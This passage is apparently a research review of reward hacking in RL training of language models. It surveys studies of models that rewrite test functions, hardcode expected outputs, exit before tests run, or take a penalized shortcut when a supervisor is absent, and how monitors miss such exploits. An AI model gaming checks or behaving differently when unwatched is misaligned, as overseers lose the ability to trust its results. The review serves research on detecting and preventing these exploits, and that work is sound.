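The hidden word spread fastest when the model couldn't improve its visible score, either because the task was too hard or because the score was already perfect. Prime Intellect even sped up the exploit by banning the letter "v", which appears in "silver". The ban made the visible reward harder to raise, so the model learned to earn the hidden reward instead.

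GRPO's formula may explain this. If all eight responses in a group have the same visible score, the size of the hidden reward makes no difference, as with novelty bonuses. If only one of them contains the word, its advantage is about 2.8 higher than the others', using the sample standard deviation. But if the visible scores vary within the group with a standard deviation of 0.18, and the word adds 0.1 to the reward, it raises a response's advantage by only about 0.55.

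Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on easy problems in their runs, but their reward works differently. Prime Intellect's hidden reward is added to the visible one, so a perfect response with "silver" still earns more than a perfect response without it. A judge that only accepts or rejects gives an exploit and a correct solution the same reward of 1, so an exploit earns nothing extra on an easy problem. Easy tasks therefore protect against exploits that replace the solution, but not against those that earn extra reward alongside it.

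In both experiments, exploits spread readily when honest success was rare. Lyu and colleagues also cite CATCH, a testbed for loopholes in coding RL, as evidence that a model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when hacking emerges.

### Exploits that accompany good answers

Judges that grade open-ended writing often give partial scores, so an exploit can add to the score that honest work earns there too. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a testbed called CHERRL to study this (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and health questions. One judge scored the quality of each response, and another added 0.5 if it had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise.

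Wang and colleagues distinguish how soon a model discovers such a bias from how fast it then exploits it. They define onset as the step at which both the extra reward and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature pass set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

They compared onset with an odds ratio measured in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. This ratio is the odds that a successful response has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio of 1 means the feature is unrelated to success. If 10% of unsuccessful responses contain self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 means about 5.6% of successful ones do.

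| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Particular format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |

Within each task, features with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes features that tend to appear in good responses more common and those that tend to appear in bad ones less common. A model's propensity to use an exploit can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the exploit's own reward.

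With only three runs per task, this evidence is suggestive at best. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is, so a feature with a ratio of 1 could appear in half the responses or almost never. Rarity may have mattered more in the two remaining settings where no hacking emerged, blessing phrases in instruction following and the particular format in health. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model would have needed much more training to find those features.

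Exploits that are harder to write seem to spread more slowly after discovery. In five of the six runs, the feature became much more common within 100 steps of onset. The exception was the particular format, which took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whether its bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded 66% of the time with the format and at least 95% with the others.

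Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for when exploits gain ground on correct solutions. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct, exploiting and rejected responses more likely, and let $h$ be the share of accepted responses that are exploits. This share grows if

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

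The first term is positive if a change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct responses. The second is never negative and grows with the exploits' share of the rewards, so exploitation can reinforce itself. While an exploit is very rare, $h$ is close to zero and the result depends almost entirely on the first term. For their share to rise, exploits must grow proportionally faster than correct responses. The derivation assumes exact gradients and a verifier that never rejects a correct response, so it describes a tendency and doesn't predict a particular step.

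### Exploits that work on many prompts

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one prompt affects its answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) isolated this effect in a network with 101,706 parameters, trained on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer.

Li and colleagues varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the number of verifier mistakes fixed, so a standard audit of the verifier's error rate would have found no difference. Before RL, 12.8% of the model's accepted responses were wrong, averaged over problems. GRPO lowered this share by about 10 percentage points when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, but raised it by 66 points when all problems shared the same one.

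Training on a problem where the verifier accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on other problems too, while training on a problem where the verifier rejects it makes it less likely. To confirm this, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, and the number of problems that shared the wrong answer no longer mattered.

In a simplified version of their theory, a wrong answer spreads if the share of problems on which it is accepted exceeds the model's overall pass rate. This is nearly the same condition as in the judge experiments, where the false-positive rate is the share of problems on which a judge accepts a string. The pass rate normally rises during training, so the condition becomes harder to meet. An exploit that would spread if found early might fail to spread if the model found it after learning to solve most of the problems. If so, settings that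 only delay the first sample of an exploit could sometimes prevent it from spreading.

The experiment is very different from a real reasoning run, because its responses are two digits long and Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers in advance. A shared wrong answer still did better than separate ones with other optimizers and learning rates, but whether either kind became more common than before training depended on the step size.

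Any given exploit fails on most of the coding problems in EleutherAI's testbed, which might help to explain why EleutherAI struggled to make Qwen3 models exploit the problems without instructions to do so. The testbed has about 750 problems and 26 types of exploit, from adding a particular string as a comment to changing the inputs from which the verifier calculates the expected outputs. Each flawed verifier is open to only one type. In one example run with a Qwen3 model, the measured rate of hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were honest but buggy programs that passed weak tests.

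EleutherAI instead suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily apply the habit of exploiting to new problems. It fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. The two models were similarly able to find exploits when asked to look for them (both found about 35%), but they differed greatly in their propensity to exploit without being asked. GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen3 exploited fewer than 5%.

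The explanations are compatible. Every problem description in the testbed includes a hint about the flaw in its verifier, so a model could learn a general habit of looking for and using hints. That habit would earn reward on every problem, whereas each trick learned separately would earn reward only rarely.

### Measuring rare propensities

Exposure is useful before training only if someone can measure the exploit's propensity. If an exploit doesn't appear in 4,000 samples, its propensity is probably below 0.075%, which corresponds to an exposure of at most 0.19 in Lyu and colleagues' runs. That bound was low enough to rule out every exploit that took hold in their 300 steps. Ruling out a propensity of 0.01% with the same confidence takes about 30,000 samples.

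EleutherAI tried to avoid this problem by starting the model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. It tested the method on checkpoints of GPT-OSS-20B saved while it was being fine-tuned on exploits. For the early checkpoints, the estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to about 100,000.

The estimates failed because most early exploits didn't come from deliberate cheating. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model had reasoned about the problem normally and happened to write code that got past the verifier. By a later checkpoint, that share had fallen to 16.7%. More complicated exploits tended to appear later, and four of the exploit types didn't appear until the model was already exploiting about 1% of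 the time overall.

This progression comes from fine-tuning, and RL may produce a different one. But if the first exploits are usually accidents, searching a model's reasoning for signs of intent will miss most of them. The measured propensity will then be too low when it is most useful for predicting which exploit comes first.

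## Do settings that sustain exploration make exploits appear sooner?

Sampling more rollouts per prompt probably makes exploits appear sooner. In the one large set of coding runs that varied this number, exploits tended to take over earlier when it was higher. There is much less evidence on temperature, clip-higher, entropy terms and novelty bonuses, and some of it suggests the opposite effect.

### What each setting should do

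The settings act at different stages of an exploit's spread, so their predicted effects differ. The last column summarizes the evidence for each prediction.

| Setting | Before the first reward | After the first reward | Tested against onset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger groups | More chances per step to sample the exploit | A stronger average push on hard prompts | Yes, onset tended to come sooner |
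| Higher temperature | Short exploits become more common, long ones may not | Depends on how far honest accuracy falls | Not with a verifier |
| Clip-higher | No effect at first, but later keeps rare tokens available | A rare exploit can grow faster | Only together with larger groups |
| Entropy term | Keeps rare exploits available | Works against any single pattern taking over | Yes, in small grid games, with no visible change |
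| Novelty bonus | More attempts, if failures can earn the bonus | An extra push that fades | No |

A limited search in October 2026 found no experiment that varies temperature, clipping or a novelty bonus on its own and records when a model starts to exploit a verifier. Such experiments may exist.

### More rollouts per prompt

The evidence on group size comes from Deng and colleagues, who ran GRPO 325 times, for a total of 75,399 training steps and more than 19.3 million rollouts. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems. In 305 of the runs, the loophole was that the model could write its own `run_tests()`. The other 20 used a loophole they call "lazy", in which the prompt asks for the most minimalist code that passes the examples shown, and passing those examples is enough for full reward. A "lazy" program counts as a hack only if it passes every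 visible example and fails every hidden test, so a sensible program that misses some edge cases doesn't count.

By default, each step had 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each. In runs with 32 or 64 rollouts per prompt, hacks could reach half of all rollouts sooner. Deng and colleagues' explanation is that more rollouts give a rare hack more chances to be sampled and then reinforced. They show the effect in plots of onset times but don't quantify it.

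The number of prompts stayed at 16, so the total number of rollouts per step grew from 256 to 512 and 1,024. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of larger groups from that of more data, and in theory the two differ. Suppose a step has $P$ prompts with $G$ rollouts each, and the model writes an exploit with a small probability $p$. The step then contains $PGp$ exploits on average. If each is the only accepted response in its group, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, and averaging over the batch divides this by $PG$. The average push towards the exploit in one step is

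$$PGp \times \frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{PG} = p\,\sqrt{G-1}$$

The average push toward the exploit doesn't depend on the number of prompts, but it roughly doubles when rollouts per prompt increase from 16 to 64, whether or not the total number of rollouts grows. On easier prompts, where honest solutions keep the accepted share of each group at $q$, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which doesn't depend on group size either. Larger groups should therefore speed up exploitation mainly on prompts where almost nothing else passes. On other prompts, extra rollouts would mostly make the first exploit appear sooner.

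Exposure predicts something else, because it counts rewarded exploits per step and ignores how strongly each one changes the model. If onset time is inversely proportional to exposure, quadrupling the rollouts should make onset come four times sooner, however they are divided among prompts. Comparing 4 prompts of 64 rollouts with 16 prompts of 16 would test this. Exposure predicts the same onset for both, while the calculation above predicts an earlier one for the larger groups. (AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, rescales gradients, so the factor of two is only a rough guide.)

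Prompt order may also have contributed. In the eight recipes that Deng and colleagues used for their main test, the runs with 32 and 64 rollouts share a random prompt order that none of the 16-rollout runs at the same learning rate use. Prompt order had a large effect on onset in their other comparisons.

All the runs sampled at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.95, so the result covers only hacks that this sampler could already reach.

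### How noisy is onset?

Onset varies a lot between identical runs, so small experiments on exploration settings are hard to trust, and a comparison of one run at each setting could easily get the direction wrong. Deng and colleagues ran each of the eight recipes ten times with the 4B model and used five runs to predict the median onset of the other five. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, and by 40% for the recipe with 32 rollouts per prompt.

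Their simulator, SimHack, did better without seeing any runs of the recipe it was predicting. For every problem it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. Deng and colleagues estimate the starting values by sampling the untrained model 1,024 times per problem (256 times for the lazy loophole). At each step the simulator draws outcomes for the scheduled problems, scores them against their group as GRPO does, and updates the model's tendencies. Without a smoothing term, the update is

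$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1+\eta_t A_t)\odot\Delta_t + \eta_t b_t$$

Here $\Delta_t$ contains the shifts in log-odds that training has caused so far for correct responses and for hacks on each problem, $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. The coefficients $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the outcomes just drawn, and the simulator learns from real runs how an outcome on one problem affects the others. The coefficient $A_t$ amplifies or shrinks existing shifts, while $b_t$ can start new ones, such as when a rewarded hack on one problem makes hacks more likely on another.

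SimHack, fitted to ten runs of the 0.6B model, predicted the median onsets of the 4B recipes with an average error of 11.3%. The rank correlation between predicted and actual medians was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for predictions from five real runs. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, and a single 4B run takes about 49.

One of the eight recipes makes SimHack's average error misleadingly low. With that recipe, which used a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of 0.00007, both SimHack and the five-run prediction had an error of exactly zero. Runs that never reach the threshold get the final step as their onset, so most of these runs probably never reached it. Without this recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, which is still good. The zero errors also suggest that lowering the learning rate, which isn't an exploration setting, can delay onset beyond the end of a run.

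SimHack can't predict the effect of a different temperature, clipping limit or entropy term, because its update includes none of them and the comparisons used to test it did not vary them.

### Why the starting rate didn't fix the onset

Deng and colleagues also found that a model with a higher hacking rate before training could take longer to reach 50%. This seems to contradict Lyu and colleagues, who predicted the first exploit from its exposure, which depends partly on the starting rate. But Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within one run, while Deng and colleagues compared different models and recipes.

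A simple example shows why both can be right. Suppose the odds of an exploit grow by 5% per step. An exploit that starts in 1% of responses reaches half of them after about 94 steps, and one that starts in 0.1% takes about 142, so within this run the more common exploit reaches half sooner. But if another recipe makes the odds grow by 10% per step, an exploit that starts in 0.1% of responses takes only about 72 steps, fewer than the one that started in 1% in the first run.

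Evidence from a second testbed fits this account. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target, but they can edit both the puzzle file and the test file. They can therefore pass by changing the target or by rewriting the test so that it always returns True. An exploit is a response that passes the test without solving the original puzzle, which the researchers can check exactly.

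Three models of about 3 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits, and all versions of each model were then trained the same way with RL. Exploitation rose most slowly in the 5% version of every model. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only the timing, since all three versions ended with exploits in about 80% of responses. So with the model and recipe fixed, teaching a model more exploits beforehand made exploitation happen sooner.

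Differences between models can be much larger. After fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which were exploits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached exploit rates of 80% to 90% during RL, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

The lazy loophole adds a complication. Among responses that passed only the visible examples, incorrect attempts at a real algorithm were fairly common at first and obvious hardcoding was much rarer, yet hardcoding came to dominate within the same runs. Deng and colleagues show, for example, a program that returns 3, 6 or 580986 for the three example inputs and 0 for everything else.

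This is a problem for exposure only if "a wrong algorithm that passes the examples" counts as one pattern. A model that tries to write a real algorithm can't predict whether its mistake will pass the examples, and each problem needs a different algorithm. Copying the example outputs works almost every time, on almost every problem, so its false-positive rate over all attempts is higher, and what the model learns on one problem carries over to the next. The hard part of using exposure in practice may be deciding what counts as one exploit.

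### What the evidence on temperature covers

The closest thing to a temperature sweep is a study that replaces the verifier with a reward for the model's own confidence, for example low token entropy. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B distilled model on coding problems this way. The model learned to earn the reward with short, confident answers. By step 100, response length had fallen from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, depending on the reward formula, while responses in a GRPO run with real tests stayed at about 5,300.

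They then tried temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and group sizes of 8, 12 and 16 rollouts, changing one setting at a time. Collapse seemed unavoidable, but both settings affected how quickly it happened. They recommend a high temperature and a moderate number of rollouts for anyone who uses such rewards.

This suggests that higher temperature delayed the exploit, but the result probably doesn't carry over to verifiers. When the reward is certainty, the model exploits it by losing variety, so anything that adds variety works against the exploit. A verifier exploit can be any response that passes, including one the model would hardly ever sample at low temperature.

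Raising the temperature may not sustain exploration for long. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that a higher sampling temperature didn't prevent entropy collapse in plain GRPO, because samples with negative advantage drawn at a high temperature sped up the collapse, while those with positive advantage raised entropy. The covariance formula predicts both effects, since a higher temperature draws more unlikely tokens. An accepted exploit sampled at a high temperature has positive advantage, so training would make it more common while suppressing unusual responses that failed.

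#### Exploit rates at two decoding temperatures

Khalifa and colleagues measured how often two trained models exploited the puzzle at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, and at temperature 1:

| Model | Training | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, then RL | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | RL only | 60.7% | 60.0% |

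The 7B model almost always rewrote the test, and the 3B model changed the target to a number it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues interpreted the 7B model's drop as a sign of mode collapse around one exploit, and the 3B model's stable rate as a sign of more varied outputs.

The numbers also fit nearly the opposite interpretation. A model with no variety left, which always exploits 60% of the puzzles and never exploits the rest, would score 60% at both temperatures. A model that exploits every puzzle with a probability of 85% would score 85% at temperature 1 and 100% at temperature 0. The larger drop could therefore mean that the 7B model was less certain. Repeated samples on the same puzzle would show which interpretation is right.

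Neither reading shows how temperature affects training. The exploit was already these models' usual response, and a higher temperature shifts probability away from the usual response. At a single choice, a model that picks the exploit 96% of the time at temperature 1 picks it about 93% of the time at 1.2. Before training, the exploit is rare, and the same increase in temperature makes a choice with a 1% probability about twice as likely. A higher temperature can therefore reduce exploits in tests of a finished model, even though it would have helped the model find them during training.

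The term "reward hacking" can mislead here too. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) reports severe reward hacking under GRPO and connects it to the difference between how models sample in training and in use. Its evidence is an average gap of 6.47% between training and evaluation accuracy. At step 240, evaluation accuracy fell from about 75% to 58.4% while training accuracy stayed high. An exploit could cause such a gap, but so could ordinary overfitting, and the gap doesn't show when any exploit began.

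### Clipping, KL penalties and novelty bonuses

Clip-higher was used in one successful attempt to make models hack, but its effect was not isolated. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three ways to cheat on coding tests, including exiting the program with a success code before the tests run. Without hints in the prompt, the fine-tuned models cheated very rarely, and the original models never did.

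To get these models to learn hacking during RL, the researchers had to encourage exploration, so they raised the upper clipping limit and the group size. Both Olmo models then learned to hack on both seeds, but the changes weren't enough to make either GPT-OSS model do so. The Olmo result fits the idea that looser clipping and larger groups help a very rare exploit spread. But the post reports no matched run with the old settings, and the two settings changed together, so either one could account for the result.

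The same project gives more direct evidence about the KL penalty, which can preserve entropy by keeping a model close to a varied reference model. Golechha and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.1 on a 32B Olmo model, with prompts that hinted at the exploits. Hacking emerged faster at lower weights. So a setting that can sustain entropy may also delay exploits, if it works by keeping the model near a starting point where exploits are rare.

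The closest evidence on novelty bonuses is the mild decline in reasoning faithfulness that Punjwani and Goldblum saw in their explorer models. They didn't count exploits or compare when they first appeared. A proper test would need at least two versions of the bonus, one applied to every response and one applied only to accepted responses.

### Entropy terms and prompts to explore

An entropy term made no visible difference in the one study that tried it against exploits. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017, into text. Some of the games have a visible reward, which the model is trained on, and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the player is supposed to complete laps but earns visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. In Absent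 Supervisor, a shortcut leads through a tile that brings a visible penalty only while a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes the penalty.

Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained using GRPO with groups of only four, learned to step back and forth over a single arrow in Boat Race and to take the shortcut in Absent Supervisor. Adding an entropy term with a coefficient of 0.01 did not remove these strategies or visibly change the training curves. With a coefficient of 0.1, the model wrote incoherent text and its reward fluctuated wildly.

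Çağatan and Zhao suggest that an entropy term changes individual tokens, while these games require following a different route over many moves. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If a route needs eight unusual moves and the model makes each with a probability of 10%, it completes the route about once in 100 million attempts. Doubling each probability to 20% raises the rate only to about once in 390,000 attempts.

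However, we can learn little from this result about whether an entropy term can make an exploit appear sooner, because the models found the Boat Race exploit almost immediately. An exploit that normally appears after hundreds of steps would be a better test.

A prompt had more effect on timing. When Çağatan and Zhao told the model to consider unexplored areas and question whether the obvious move was best, it explored more at first in Absent Supervisor. Once it found the shortcut, it settled on the same strategy as before. Here encouraging exploration delayed the exploit, probably because the exploit was the model's first choice and trying anything else left fewer rollouts for it.

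### Can low entropy lock a model into an exploit?

If a model already favors an exploit, losing entropy can stop it from sampling anything better. Çağatan and Zhao explain their results this way, arguing that the models are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy immediately, and that training then reinforces it before they discover the safe one. If so, more exploration would reduce exploitation.

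But sampling the intended behavior helps only if it earns more visible reward than the exploit. This differs between the games:

| Game | What the trained models did | Would the intended behavior earn more visible reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | Stepped back and forth, for a reward of about 22 | Hardly: a model that completed laps earned about 24 |
| Absent Supervisor | Took the shortcut | No, when the supervisor is absent |
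| Island Navigation | Often walked into the water, which ends the game | Yes: reaching the goal earns about 45 |

The 24 in Boat Race comes from Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without any training on the game and got nearly the maximum hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao put the maximum visible reward at roughly 50 and call the lap-completing strategy globally optimal. But if a model that laps almost perfectly earns only 24, GRPO would do little to reinforce laps over other strategies, even after the model sampled them.

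In Absent Supervisor, the problem is the reward itself. The trained 14B model reached a visible reward of about 40, close to the maximum, and a hidden score of about 25. The 7B model's two successful seeds had the same gap of 15, with a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The larger model was thus better at the game as measured by the visible reward, but it behaved no more safely. More exploration would presumably have led the smaller model to the same result.

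Island Navigation is the clearest case of lock-in, although walking into the water isn't strictly an exploit because the visible reward matches what the designers wanted. The game deducts a point for each step, so ending it early scores better than wandering aimlessly, and the models learned to head for the water instead of the goal. One of the 14B runs reached the goal and scored about 45, so the model was capable of the better strategy. More effective exploration should help in this game, but the entropy term with a coefficient of 0.01 didn't provide it.

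An ordinary verifier gives a reward of 0 or 1, so an exploit that always passes already earns the maximum, and no honest solution can beat it. More varied attempts can help the model abandon an exploit only if the exploit sometimes fails and an alternative passes more often. On hard problems, honest attempts usually pass less often than a working exploit, so extra variety is more likely to lead the model from an unreliable exploit to a better one than back to honest work.

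#### How hard is it to recover from low entropy?

Jin, Zhao and colleagues took models that had collapsed under certainty rewards and trained them for 40 more steps with GRPO and real tests to see whether they would recover. Models that had spent 50 steps on one such reward, self-certainty, reached 15.1% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as the 15.4% from GRPO alone. The model that had spent 105 steps on it reached only 12.0%. The researchers attribute this failure to a drop in entropy from 1.06 to 0.14 nats per token.

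Models trained on other certainty rewards recovered better from almost equally low entropy. After 105 steps on a reward for low token entropy, one model started GRPO at about 0.13 nats and reached 14.8%, with its score still rising. Another model, trained on the gap between its two most likely tokens, reached 14.2% from a similar starting point. Low entropy clearly slowed recovery in some cases, but whether a model could recover must also have depended on what it had learned to write while its entropy was falling.

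#### Pessimism's Paradox

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, make the broadest claim that low entropy speeds up exploitation. They first trained Qwen3-14B on pairs of preferred and rejected responses with direct preference optimization (DPO), where a coefficient $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to a reference model. They then trained each version further against the average score of three learned reward models and compared that score with accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of total damage was 31.1 for the lowest $\beta$, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest. The highest-$\beta$ version also crossed their hacking threshold first. They argue that a high $\beta$ compresses entropy, and that the optimizer then quickly finds the reward models' blind spots.

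The mathematics doesn't support the first step. A proposition in the paper states that entropy never increases with $\beta$, but the proof in its appendix derives the opposite, that entropy never decreases. The proof also leaves out a term for the reference model. In the ideal solution, each response has a probability proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and the full derivative is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{H}}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left[\frac{\text{Var}(r)}{\beta} + \text{Cov}(r, \log p_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

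The first term is never negative. Entropy can fall as $\beta$ grows only if the second term is negative and outweighs the first, which requires the reward to favor responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the reward favors the rarer one just enough to make them equally likely at $\beta = 1$. A larger $\beta$ then moves the model back towards 90/10 and lowers its entropy. If the reward favors the common response instead, a larger $\beta$ raises entropy, so there is no general rule for whether increasing $\beta$ raises or lowers it.

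The measurements don't support the explanation either. Entropy after DPO was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions, and the version with the highest $\beta$ gained a little entropy during the later training. $\beta$ also set the strength of a penalty in that later stage, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points. With only three values of $\beta$, a perfect increasing order would occur by chance one time in six. The damage measure also looks unstable, since one run's gap between normalized rewards reached minus 3 million. The experiment may still show that staying close to a reference model doesn't always prevent exploitation of a learned reward, but it offers little evidence about entropy.

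### Do exploits come later if the model finds honest solutions sooner?

In theory, settings that sustain exploration can make exploits appear sooner. With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, an exploit becomes more common only while it passes more often than the model's other responses. If the model gets good enough at solving the tasks honestly before it finds the exploit, training can no longer favor the exploit.

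Suppose an exploit passes 60% of the time, and the model's pass rate starts at 20% and rises by one percentage point per step. The exploit can spread only if the model finds it within 40 steps. If the run samples 0.0128 rewarded exploits per step on average, it has about a 40% chance of sampling at least one in that time. Doubling the rate of rewarded exploits raises this to about 64%. Doubling the speed of honest learning instead cuts the window to 20 steps and the chance to about 23%. If more exploration doubles both, the chance stays at 40%. An exploit usually needs more than one early reward to take hold. Still, the comparison shows that more exploration increases the risk only when it raises the rate of rewarded exploits by a larger factor than the speed of honest learning.

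Several results fit the idea that success at solving problems honestly delays or prevents exploits. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with RL without earlier fine-tuning, six improved at the real puzzle and never learned to exploit the loophole, even though it was open throughout. Among the models that did exploit it, some switched after their honest scores had stopped rising. Others abandoned correct solutions they had already been finding, so honest success did not always prevent exploits. Golechha and colleagues saw more consistent hacking after switching to a harder problem set, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only about 5%.

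The results on prompt order show that the timing of honest success also matters. In the runs of Deng and colleagues, an easy-first order led to an earlier onset of hacking than many other orders, even though it gives a model plenty of honest reward at the beginning. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when correct responses are too rare to compete much with a hack. If so, honest success on the problems a model is currently training on protects it, and early success on other problems doesn't replace that.

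Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to pick four hand-designed orders of the same problems, then tested them in real runs. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders (random, easy first, and the problems most prone to hacking first or last). Before onset, the share of correct responses without hacks was 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the delay didn't impair learning of the task. The delay also required no change in group size, temperature or entropy. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

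No one seems to have measured how an exploration setting changes both how fast a model learns to solve problems and how fast it finds exploits. Deng and colleagues recorded the data needed to do this for group size, namely the shares of correct responses and hacks at every step, and plan to release them. If runs with 64 rollouts per prompt also learned to solve the problems faster, the earlier step at which they began hacking could overstate how much larger groups hasten hacking at a given level of problem-solving skill.

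## How can a training run keep exploring without reinforcing exploits?

A model can sample an exploit many times without harm if training never reinforces it. Sampling an exploit that the verifier would have accepted is even useful, because developers can then find and fix the flaw. Most defenses therefore leave sampling alone and change what the model learns from its attempts.

Making exploits too rare to sample is often impractical. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with the same `run_tests()` loophole that Deng and colleagues used, drawing 256 rollouts per step. In the first runs of this environment, only 0.09% of the model's responses before RL tried to replace the test function, yet the exploit took over within about 80 to 100 steps. At the starting rate, an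 attempt occurs every four or five steps, so the model had probably made around 20 by then. The starting rate would have to be about 90 times lower to expect less than one attempt in 400 steps, but lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 makes a choice with a 1% probability only about three times rarer.

### Testing the verifier before training

Developers can find some exploits without training anything, using a technique called fuzzing. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generates wrong answers of known kinds and gives each one to two versions of a verifier, one with deliberate bugs and one stricter. An answer that only the buggy version accepts points to a missing check.

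A buggy math verifier that accepted the first number it found passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, and comparing numbers more precisely cut it to zero. A buggy code verifier passed 55 of 100 wrong programs, some of which just printed the expected output. Checking returned values instead of printed text cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

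Ray also tested open-source verifiers. One of them, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the correct value in prose without marking it as the final answer. Whether these count as errors depends on how strictly the task requires that format. A verifier built on the algebra library SymPy rejected all 10. Ray presents its lower acceptance rate, 40% instead of 50%, as a drawback of strictness, but both verifiers accepted all 40 correct answers, so this test shows no such drawback.

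Fuzzing estimates how often a verifier accepts a wrong pattern, which is only one factor in exposure. Ray didn't train a language model, and the wrong answers came from templates. A real model might never write those answers, and it may find a trick the templates don't include.

### Penalizing or dropping flagged responses

A monitor can flag exploits during training, and the trainer can then penalize the flagged rollouts or drop them from the update. In the first runs of the LeetCode environment, with three seeds per setting, models trained without a monitor exploited 79% of test problems. With perfect labels, penalizing flagged rollouts kept this rate near zero and dropping them kept it at 0.9%, and both gave better coding scores than training without the loophole. When 10% of the labels were wrong at random, the penalty failed in one of the three runs, and the average exploit rate was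 15%. The workshop paper *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* likewise reports that its best interventions matched the scores of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in exploits.

Realistic monitors did much worse over ten seeds and 400 steps. Wong and colleagues tested an LLM judge (Qwen3 235B) and a probe (a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input). They counted a run as exploited if exploits outnumbered correct responses, or if the share of correct responses fell below half its starting level. Most runs were still exploited with either monitor. Coding scores ended slightly above the starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe.

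The size of the penalty matters because even a good monitor misses some exploits. Suppose a monitor is 90% accurate and the penalty cancels the 3 points for passing the tests. An exploit then earns 0.5 points for compiling when flagged and the full 3.5 when missed, or 0.8 on average. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25 when the model solves 35% of its problems. By the same calculation, an honest attempt earns only 0.8 at a solve rate of 20%, the model's starting rate. On problems the model solves less often than that, the exploit still earns more on average.

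Halving the penalty would favor the exploit on any problem the model solves less than 60% of the time, while doubling it would make the exploit worse than an honest attempt at any solve rate. As expected, weak penalties failed to stop exploitation in the experiments, but in the setting with a doubled penalty that grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only incorrect responses.

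### What happens to exploits the monitor misses

Acting on detected exploits can speed up undetected ones, because GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group. Suppose the verifier accepts four exploits in a group of eight and rejects the other four responses, and the monitor flags three of the exploits. The fourth exploit's advantage depends on what the trainer does with those three:

| Treatment of the three flagged exploits | Advantage of the missed exploit |
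|---|---|
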